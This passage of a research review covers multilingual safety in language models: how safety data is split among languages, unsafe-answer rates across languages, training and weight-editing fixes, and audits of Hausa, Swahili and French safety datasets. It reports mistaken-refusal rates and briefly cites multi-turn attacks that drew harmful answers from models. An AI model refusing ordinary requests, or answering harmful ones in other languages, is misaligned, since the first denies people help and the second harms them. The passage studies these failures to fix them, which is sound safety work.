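Outside English, the safety-trained model clearly won, with an average cost of 41.6%, although it had seen about 3,300 fewer examples in each language. Yoon and colleagues' explanation, that the safety training had little effect outside English, does not fully account for this, because the two models should then have tied, with costs near 50%. Something in the 20,000 English examples must have improved the safety-trained model's answers in other languages. These examples may have contained fuller answers than Aya's, or the ones about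 requests that only look harmful may have made the model more willing to answer. In English, refusals could have cancelled out such a benefit.

The design cannot separate these explanations because the two sets of 20,000 examples differed in language and source as well as subject. Training four models would give a clearer answer. Two would be trained on 20,000 additional ordinary examples and two on 20,000 safety examples. In each pair, one model's examples would all be in English and the other's would be divided among the six languages. Comparing the two safety-trained models would show the effect of spreading a fixed amount of safety data across languages, and comparing the other two would show how much of that effect comes from the language mix alone.

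Yoon and colleagues also did not report Safety Gain, the measure of protection, for the matched pair. A small loss of helpfulness in Thai could therefore mean that the model learned to refuse only dangerous Thai requests, or that it hardly learned to refuse in Thai at all. The experiment does not show that a language avoids harm when it has no safety data. If the model answers more of the dangerous requests in that language, its apparent helpfulness is no benefit.

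The Chinese result may reflect how safety examples were allocated among languages. Chinese was close to English in the released model but 16 points lower in the matched pair, where it had no safety examples. The researchers suggest that Qwen3's developers did much more alignment work in Chinese. That is plausible, but the released model is also four times as large and was trained very differently.

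Korean is missing from the table because both trained models often produced short, broken Korean text. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the small models, since the released Qwen3 writes Korean normally. They also report that the text began with template fragments, so the examples used to fill Korean's share may have been partly responsible. If so, the 10,000 Korean examples were much less useful for training than the same number of English examples.

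### Changing the language of the safety data

Other experiments do vary the languages of the safety data, but they mostly measure protection. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on safety preferences in one language at a time, for 11 languages. Training on English produced the fewest unsafe answers across languages, French also did well, and Latvian and Lithuanian did worst. Models usually did fairly well in the language of their training data, and related languages such as Polish and Czech had similar results.

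An English safety example may protect speakers of several languages, which weakens the case for giving every language an equal share of a small safety budget. But when trained only on English preferences, a larger Llama model was less safe in low-resource languages than the smaller one. Leaving English out of a multilingual mix gave stable results for both models, so English data is not essential.

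How well protection carries over between languages also depends on the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), models received safety training in high-resource languages alone. Gemma 2 then gave unsafe answers to only 1.2% of harmful requests in one multilingual test, while Qwen3-8B did so for 5.9% on the same test and 23.4% on another. Adding data in other languages made the transfer more reliable. A division of safety data that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

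### Models that are less safe in English

Researchers often find that models refuse fewer harmful requests outside English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four open models in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both refused every request in English, but in Somali Llama 3.1 refused 7% and Gemma 2 refused 60%. These figures overstate the difference in actual harm if the models write Somali too poorly for their answers to be dangerous. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgments, found that protection tended to be only slightly weaker outside English and that the gap varied with the type of harm.

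In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on 315 requests, each in ten languages, and collected ten answers to each version. In 22 configurations, English had the highest rate of unsafe answers, the reverse of the usual pattern.

The 22 configurations come from six models (four Grok, one DeepSeek and one Claude), because the researchers ran each of 16 models with up to four settings for the randomness of its answers. The reversal was large in Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. It must have been small in absolute terms in DeepSeek, whose overall rate of unsafe answers was about 3%.

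A model could appear safer in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers for this and found signs of incomprehension in about 2%. Excluding those answers changed the rates by less than a percentage point. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset. These included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first, so which models show the pattern depends partly on the test.

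### Separating a hard request from a hard language

A rate of unsafe answers mixes together several causes. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Their formula for the chance that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])).

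In the first inner bracket, θ_j is the model's general safety, and δ_jL is how much safer or less safe it is in that language. In the second, which describes the difficulty of responding safely, β_i is how difficult the request is in English, γ_L is the difficulty the language adds across all requests, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of that particular request in that language. The factor α_i measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

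Suppose α is 1, a model's general safety is 2, and a request has a hardness of 0.5. The model then responds safely in English 82% of the time. If Swahili adds a difficulty of 0.5 to every request and the model has no further weakness in Swahili, the chance of a safe response falls to 73%. If this request also has a specific gap of 1 in Swahili, the chance falls to 50%. A developer who found such a gap could look for a bad translation or a missing type of safety example, instead of adding Swahili data at random.

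The answers alone cannot determine all of these numbers, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili request would leave every prediction the same. The researchers therefore chose 40 requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and kept their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps were small. In simulations based on their data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen requests did not have stable difficulty, so individual estimates of τ are uncertain. The English reversal is more certain because it also appears in the raw rates.

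Gaps specific to a request were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and were larger for theft and weapons than for discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but bad translations caused some of the largest ones. One Bengali version translated "drugs", meaning illegal drugs, as medicine, so a model could appear unsafe for answering what looked like a question about selling medicine.

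Differences like these also occur outside safety. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, on average, 48% of the mathematics problems it tested differed significantly in difficulty between English and another language, after adjusting for overall performance.

The study of 61 configurations provides little evidence about lost helpfulness. An AI judge rated 45 of its 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about protecting a credit card from criminals, but the study counted refusals of these requests as safe. *HealMed* (2026) found that commercial models very rarely refused ordinary medical questions outright. GPT-4o refused most often, with 1.5% of questions in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages. However, these questions were less likely to trigger a refusal than the ones Yoon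 and colleagues used, and counting refusals does not detect answers that leave out useful detail.

These developers do not publish how they divided their safety data among languages, and Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal, so we cannot conclude that English received too little safety data. Most of the models were smaller, faster versions, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

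### Teaching a model from its own English behaviour

A model that answers a dangerous request in a low-resource language may still represent the request internally as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) scored the harmfulness of requests in 23 languages using only models' internal representations. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even in some cases where the model seldom refused. If models already represent harmfulness in these languages, a developer may only need to link that representation to refusal, without collecting new answers in each language.

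*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same request in Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and reply in Bengali. Training adjusts the student to bring its next-word probabilities closer to the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. The developer needs translated requests but no example answers.

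Some words matter more than others, because the start of a refusal largely settles whether the answer is safe. The method therefore weights each word by

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word).

If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the preferred word a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. The weight falls to 0.045 if the student's probability is 0.95.

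The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe or unusable answer with the version of the method that trains on the teacher's answers.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Qwen3 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali (in training) | 14.0% | 0.6% | 22.2% | 4.8% |
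| Javanese (not in training) | 39.4% | 11.1% | 19.7% | 17.5% |
| Swahili (not in training) | 69.5% | 6.0% | 94.9% | 63.8% |
| Average of ten languages | 21.2% | 2.9% | 21.7% | 9.9% |

Protection spread well to Swahili in Llama. In Qwen3, most of the remaining Swahili failures were unusable answers (57.1 of the 63.8 percentage points), because the model could not write Swahili well enough to refuse properly. Qin and colleagues note that the method needs good translations of the requests and a model with strong English safeguards. Because it can transfer only what the model already does in English, it would be less useful for a model that is less safe in English, such as Grok.

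Llama's accuracy fell slightly on multilingual exam questions, from 48.2% to 46.6%, and barely changed on mathematics. Qwen3 improved on both. These tests rarely trigger refusals, so they cannot show whether the method raised Safety Cost.

### Editing weights instead of training

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, avoid training altogether. They look for the small set of a model's internal units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. They then calculate a change to the weights of those units, ΔW, that minimises

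‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

Here X_harmful and X_harmless hold the units' inputs for the two kinds of request, and D is the difference between the units' current response in a low-resource language and their response in English. The first term brings the response to harmful requests closer to the English one. The second penalises changes in how the model handles harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants γ and λ set the strength of the second and third terms. A formula gives the best solution directly, without repeated training. The researchers also limit the complexity of the edit to avoid overfitting the few example requests.

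The table compares the method with MPO by the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests. MPO trains a model on preference data so that it separates safe from unsafe answers as clearly in other languages as in English.

| Model and language | Before | Edited | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Japanese | 149 | 81 | 78 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Bengali | 179 | 144 | 152 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hebrew | 109 | 115 | 135 | 109 |
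| Qwen2.5 7B, Japanese | 39 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

Editing usually improved safety, but the Llama model became slightly less safe in Hebrew, and both models still answered many harmful Bengali requests. For the Qwen model, training worked much better than editing in Bengali, and combining the two worked better still. Liang and colleagues tested only models with up to seven billion parameters. Like Qin and colleagues, they measured usefulness with exam questions and mathematics, and most of those scores changed little.

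*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes related methods, including copying layers from a safer model. It also cites an experiment in which multilingual models were trained on another model's refusals, which in some cases raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.6 percentage points. Ambiguous refusals caused the increase, and filtering them out reduced it. Data selection can therefore still matter when a developer copies safety behaviour from another model instead of collecting its own safety data.

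### Losing protection in later training

Developers often train a finished model further on ordinary tasks, and this can weaken its refusals more in some languages than in others. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight languages and used each version to train six small models. After training in Portuguese, one Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, the same model generally complied less often after training in other languages, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

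Further training on harmless examples can reduce refusals even in a language that the new data doesn't include. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), training on harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese lowered the refusal rate in Swahili by 9.3 percentage points. A second training set, drawn from Aya, produced no detectable fall in Swahili refusals, so the choice of harmless examples may matter as well as their language.

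## Auditing safety datasets one language at a time

Developers seldom publish how they divide their own safety data among languages, but researchers can examine public datasets. A dataset that covers 14 languages may hold thousands of examples by native speakers in one language and a few hundred machine translations in another. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) therefore audits each language slice (the part of a dataset in one language) separately. It uses Hausa, a West African language, as its example of a language with few resources, Swahili as a middle case, and French as a language with many.

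The audit, from August 2026, covers 20 datasets and one re-test of an existing dataset. These supplied 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. The totals include the Hausa part of NaijaOffens, an unreleased collection of tweets in Nigerian languages, although the paper also lists it as dropped.

For each slice, the researchers filled in a 31-field form covering who wrote the examples, whether a speaker of the language reviewed them, how many there are, which harms they concern and whether others can obtain them. They checked the answers against each paper's methods and tables and, where they could, the released files. They then rated each slice from "none" to "severe" on six kinds of gap.

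| Kind of gap | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Origin of the text | TukaBench, a set of harmful requests in African languages, began as English text that software translated and speakers corrected |
| Agreement between annotators | Only 6 of the 25 slices have a published agreement figure for that language |
| Access | TukaBench's release contains 300 of the 986 Hausa items that its paper describes |
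| Types of harm | No dataset has self-harm examples in Hausa |
| Reuse of the same text | A Swahili set of 101,014 items merges three older collections |
| Measured quality | One project's Hausa translations scored lower than its Swahili translations |

Only origin and access grew steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa. Agreement was weakest in Swahili, where one dataset had a kappa of 0.13, while the highest kappa in Hausa was 0.75. Swahili also had the most slices, but four of its datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, so adding their sizes would count many texts more than once.

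### Harms with no native examples

The next table shows the best source of examples for each type of harm. "Native" means that people wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means that native speakers reworked a translation to suit their culture.

| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
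| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native (partial) | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Neither Hausa nor Swahili has native examples on self-harm or sexual content. People often discuss both subjects indirectly, so translated English requests can miss the expressions that a Hausa or Swahili speaker would use. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected Swahili tweets about an election, while French has none, so the amount of text in a language does not explain every gap in the table.

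The list of harms also affects the result. One Hausa dataset contains 14 native requests about violence against individuals, but none of the six categories covers such violence. Onuoha and colleagues define extremism as ideological or communal violence, so these requests add nothing to the Hausa column.

Two datasets from October 2026 add Hausa data, but neither fills the gap in native examples. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides about 2,000 requests in each of ten African languages, including Hausa and Swahili. Its categories include sexual content, but self-harm has no category of its own. A language model wrote English requests about situations in particular African countries, Google's software translated them, and speakers of the languages corrected the translations.

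In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) translated 10,000 English preference comparisons into Hausa. Hausa speakers corrected 3,000 of them, partly to restore harmful meaning, which translation software tends to soften. The other 7,000 were not corrected, and each paired two safe answers of different quality. Adding these to preference training left the rate of mistaken refusals at 11%, although adding them to instruction training lowered it from 40.5% to 24.5%. The total of 10,000 therefore overstates how much the data can teach a model about the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

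Collecting native-language data on these subjects is feasible. For *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a small team of native speakers wrote safety requests in Kazakh first and then translated them into English. In one request, the user asks who they can tell about wanting to hurt themselves, which calls for support and not just a refusal.

### One cutoff for eleven languages

The measured gap in quality comes from the benchmark in *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark started with questions that experts in several African countries wrote to provoke unsafe answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a short policy on how a chatbot should respond. Other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the policy, and Google's software translated everything.

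An automatic scorer based on a GPT model then rated the translations in the test set from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a policy and its conversation only if both scored above 70, and they used the same threshold for every language. They set it after one native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo had read 20 pairs.

| Language | Average policy score | Pairs before | Pairs kept | Retention rate |
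|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 95.3 | 345 | 345 | 100% |
| Akan | 94.7 | 313 | 313 | 100% |
| Swahili | 93.3 | 435 | 435 | 100% |
| Zulu | 82.9 | 344 | 318 | 92% |
| Xhosa | 69.7 | 391 | 263 | 67% |
| Hausa | 66.4 | 468 | 278 | 59% |
| Luganda | 62.1 | 166 | 74 | 45% |
| Yoruba | 54.3 | 317 | 144 | 45% |
| Nyanja | 48.6 | 144 | 39 | 27% |
| Igbo | 42.6 | 388 | 98 | 25% |
| Tumbuka | 0.0 | 261 | 0 | 0% |

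The policies caused most of the losses. Conversations averaged above 92 in every language except Tumbuka, where they averaged 0.38. A score that close to zero suggests the translator or the scorer failed outright in Tumbuka.

The Hausa test pairs averaged 66.4 before filtering, and Abdullahi and colleagues removed those that fell below the threshold. They did not score the training pairs, because scoring was expensive. Onuoha and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they write that the Hausa material fell below the threshold but that the researchers "retained and released" it. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about 670 of the 1,656 in Hausa and 1,390 of the 1,854 in Igbo would fail. Much of the Igbo training data may therefore be badly translated, even though Igbo has almost as many training pairs as Swahili, which has 1,899.

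The Hausa policies concern Nigeria and the Swahili ones Kenya, but Onuoha and colleagues treat the comparison as controlled because both languages went through the same process. The Nigerian policies may have been harder to translate, since all three Nigerian languages averaged below 70, while both Ghanaian languages, Akan and Ewe, averaged above 94.

The scorer may also have missed errors in Akan and Ewe, which no native speaker checked. Azime and colleagues report that one web corpus contains 630 megabytes of Hausa text but only 25 megabytes of Twi, a variety of Akan. With so little text available, translations into Akan are unlikely to be much better than those into Hausa. The scores alone cannot show whether the Hausa translations were worse or were scored more strictly.

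### How far the audit's findings extend

One person rated each slice, and the three researchers discussed only the doubtful cases. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often two people would give the same rating, although they fault other datasets for omitting such figures. Their ratings of "moderate" and "severe" are therefore less reliable than facts that anyone can check, such as the number of items in a release. They published the completed form with their reasons, so other researchers can dispute individual ratings.

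The audit has only one language at each resource level, so it cannot separate the effect of scarce resources from other differences between Hausa and Swahili. Hausa has about 77 million speakers and the second-largest amount of web text among the ten languages in AfriGuard. Wolof has only five megabytes of web text, so its gaps could be much worse. The researchers found datasets through citations and targeted searches, and they expect they missed some. Still, Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and also concluded that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than languages in other multilingual regions.

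The audit is weaker evidence of how models behave. Onuoha and colleagues note that the only multi-turn safety conversations in Hausa or Swahili came from UbuntuGuard's synthetic data. They connect this shortage to another study, in which multi-turn attacks drew harmful answers from recent models in about 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. But they report that such attacks work about as well in English. A shortage of African-language data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the attacks succeed.

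Many of the audited datasets are tests or collections of labelled posts, and commercial developers may have private safety data that fills some of the gaps. A survey of finished datasets also doesn't usually show what a filter removed, but a developer who has the unfiltered data can check this directly.

### Following each group through the filters

A developer can begin by counting each group's examples before applying any selection rules and again after each rule, and by recording which rule removed each example. *ATCCaps* (2026), which describes a collection of air traffic control recordings, reports monthly retention rates that ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%, partly because sound quality varied. A developer of safety data could publish the same kind of table by language, with separate columns for native, translated and human-checked examples. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language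 Systems* also recommends saving a version of the data after every change and keeping enough records to reverse a decision.

If retention rates differ, the developer can score the same content in each group to check for a consistent difference in scores, as researchers have done with reward models and AI judges in 23 languages. For UbuntuGuard, people would translate the same policies into Hausa, Swahili and Akan, and the developer would compare the scores.

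Speakers of the language should also review real examples, including ones the rule dropped. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check on pretraining text in Dutch and several other languages. Staff sort a sample from each source by score and read examples from different score ranges, especially near the cutoffs. The researchers warn that a language filter may score a Dutch dialect as "less Dutch" and remove it, so they adjust the cutoffs for each source after reading the samples.

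Examples near the cutoff help a developer decide where to move it, but estimating an error rate requires random samples of both the kept and the dropped examples. Suppose a rule keeps 100 of 1,000 examples in a language, and reviewers judge 90% of the kept sample and 10% of the dropped sample to be good. Then about 90 of the kept examples and 90 of the 900 dropped ones are good, so the rule discarded about half of the good data. If only 1% of the dropped examples were good, the rule would have kept about 91% of the good data, and its low retention rate would not be a concern.

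A small error in judging dropped examples therefore matters a lot when a rule drops nearly everything. If reviewers read 50 dropped examples and find that 10 were good, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Two reviewers should read some of the same examples, without seeing each other's answers or the rule's decision. Their agreement figures also need careful interpretation. In AfriGuard, the three Wolof annotators agreed perfectly on both labelling tasks, but annotators in languages with low initial agreement had reviewed their labels again before the researchers calculated the final figures.

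### Checking combinations of groups

Counting examples separately by language and by harm can hide combinations that have no examples. A dataset may have plenty of examples in Hausa and about self-harm but none about self-harm in Hausa. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a systematic way to find such gaps in databases.

They define a pattern as a choice of values for some attributes, with the others left open. "Hausa, any harm" and "Hausa, self-harm" are both patterns. A pattern's coverage is the number of examples that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a chosen minimum. Suppose a safety dataset has these counts and the minimum is 30.

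| Language | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual content | Any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 300 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Swahili | 120 | **12** | 45 | 177 |
| Hausa | 80 | **0** | **8** | 88 |
| Wolof | 9 | 3 | 6 | **18** |
| Any language | 1,109 | 315 | 459 | 1,883 |

Seven patterns are uncovered, but the developer needs to see only the four in bold. Wolof has too few examples in total, so listing each Wolof harm separately would add nothing. Asudeh and colleagues call the patterns in bold maximal uncovered patterns, meaning that each falls below the minimum but every more general pattern that contains it meets the minimum.

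Running this check before and after filtering shows whether a gap was already in the original data or was created by the filter. If the original data had no Hausa self-harm examples, someone has to write them. If it had 60 and a filter removed them all, the developer should examine the filter.

Some gaps in safety datasets are deliberate. Lemofouet, Uzor and their co-authors left privacy violations, copyright, white-collar crime and animal abuse out of their Hausa dataset because they considered them irrelevant or unimportant in the Hausa context. Azime and colleagues included both privacy and copyright in their Hausa data, so the decision to exclude those two is at least open to dispute.

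The number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. With 31 languages, ten harms and two kinds of request, dangerous and harmless, there are 620 full combinations, and 30 examples of each would make 18,600. Asudeh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always list every maximal uncovered pattern quickly, because there can be too many of them. But gaps that involve only one or two attributes are usually the most serious and are much easier to find. Their software found these in about ten seconds in a test on a million Airbnb listings with 35 yes-or-no attributes.

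They also wrote an algorithm that suggests which examples to collect. One new example can help fill several holes. If a developer also tracks conversation length, one long Hausa conversation about self-harm counts towards "Hausa, self-harm", "Hausa, long" and "self-harm, long".

The minimum of 30 is a statistical rule of thumb, which Asudeh and colleagues tested on records of 6,889 people in a dataset about reoffending. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether each person had offended before. Its overall accuracy was 76%, but when they left every Hispanic woman out of the training data, its accuracy on 20 Hispanic women was below 50%. Adding up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data raised the accuracy for this group, with smaller gains after about 40. The test only weakly supports a general rule, because each of the 20 women accounts for 5 percentage points of accuracy. A language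 model learning when to refuse may also need far more examples than a classifier that uses four facts about each person.

Some groups also need fewer training examples than others. When the training data had no examples from the "other races" category, accuracy was 59% for men in that category and 39% for women, apparently because the men more closely resembled other people in the data.

### How many examples a comparison needs

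Retention rates vary by chance, so a developer who audits a sample needs to know how large a difference the sample can reveal. For two groups of equal size with true retention rates p₁ and p₂, the number of examples needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called the test's "power". For rates of 10% and 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1464 / 0.0016, or about 720 examples from each group before filtering.

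| True retention rates | Examples needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 3.7% | 250 |
| 10% and 6% | 720 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 |

If the dominant group is so large that its rate of 10% is known almost exactly, about 390 examples from the smaller group are enough to detect a rate of 6%.

The formula assumes that the rule's decisions on different examples are independent, but in safety data they often aren't. In AfriGuard, for example, each situation produced four requests. If a filter's decisions on requests from the same situation had a correlation of 0.5, the required number of examples would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, or about 1,800.

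Many languages have far less safety data than this. With 270 examples in each of two languages, a developer would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference between keeping 10% of examples and keeping 6%. With 50 examples, the rule would keep about five at the higher rate and three at the lower. If it kept three, the rate for similar examples could plausibly be anything from 2% to 16%. With so few examples, a result that is not statistically significant is no evidence that the rule treats the language fairly.

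The developer still knows which 47 examples the rule removed, and needs statistics only to predict how the rule would treat other examples. A speaker of the language can read all 50 examples in an afternoon and decide whether the removals were justified. Combining several small languages would give a larger sample, but it could hide that the rule is too strict for one language and too lenient for another.

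Large audits have the opposite problem of flagging differences that arise by chance. If a developer compares 310 combinations of language and harm at the 5% level, about 15 will look different even if the rule treats them all alike. The flagged combinations are best used to decide which data to read first.

### When group labels are wrong or private

All these counts depend on knowing which group an example belongs to. Language labels can be badly wrong, as with Moroccan Arabic in the FineWeb2 corpus. Onuoha and colleagues first listed one dataset under Hausa because of a description elsewhere, then found that it contained no Hausa.

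A correct label can also be too broad. One of the Swahili datasets in the audit has 6,345 tweets that mix Swahili and English and only 211 in Swahili alone. Another is about 8% pure Swahili. All the Hausa data is in the Latin alphabet, although some people write Hausa in Ajami, a script based on Arabic. A developer who counted examples only by language would not notice that none were in Ajami. Recording each example's script and allowing more than one language label per example would help.

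Dialect and identity are harder to label because the text may give few clues. For instance, native speakers checked C4 texts that a dialect model had labeled as African American Language and found no features of the dialect in most of them. Self-descriptions, such as those on websites' "about" pages, require less guessing but cover only people who publish them.

Wrong labels usually make a difference harder to detect. Suppose a rule keeps 10% of the dominant group's examples and 6% of a dialect's, but half of the examples labeled as that dialect belong to the dominant group. The measured rate for the dialect would be 8%, and the developer would need about 3,200 examples per group to detect the difference, instead of 720. But labeling errors can exaggerate a difference if the same words affect both the label and the filter.

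For data that people write on request, a developer can ask contributors to state their dialect or background voluntarily, but this creates a privacy risk. The reoffending data, for example, contains only two widowed Hispanic people, and Asudeh and colleagues mention that both had offended several times. Anyone who knows that a particular widowed Hispanic person is in the data therefore learns something about that person's record. Withholding small counts from publication would prevent this, but the audit is meant to find small counts. A developer could store the answers separately from the texts, let a few auditors see the full table, and publish only that a combination has fewer than, say, ten examples.

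### Groups that nobody listed

The method for finding uncovered patterns requires an expert to choose the attributes, so it cannot find a missing dialect if dialect is not one of them. Similarly, an audit based on a list of harms can miss harms that are not on the list. Azime and colleagues consulted two specialists in AI ethics and governance in Africa when they drew up their categories, which led them to include manipulation and deception that may be legal but is ethically questionable. Every model they tested did very badly at identifying this category in African languages, with an F1 score of at most 0.17. The low scores may partly reflect overlap with the categories for crime and political manipulation, but a developer who used a standard list would not have measured performance on this category.

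Software can help suggest groups. Dodge and colleagues sorted the pages removed from C4 into clusters by vocabulary, without having to name subjects in advance. A developer could cluster all the examples before filtering, compare retention rates between clusters, and ask speakers to read the clusters with the lowest rates.

However, clustering by vocabulary tends to group examples by subject and may spread a dialect or community across many clusters. A group with only a few dozen examples may not form a cluster at all. Reviewers are more likely to notice such a group if the developer also asks them an open question, such as whose way of writing appears only in the dropped examples.
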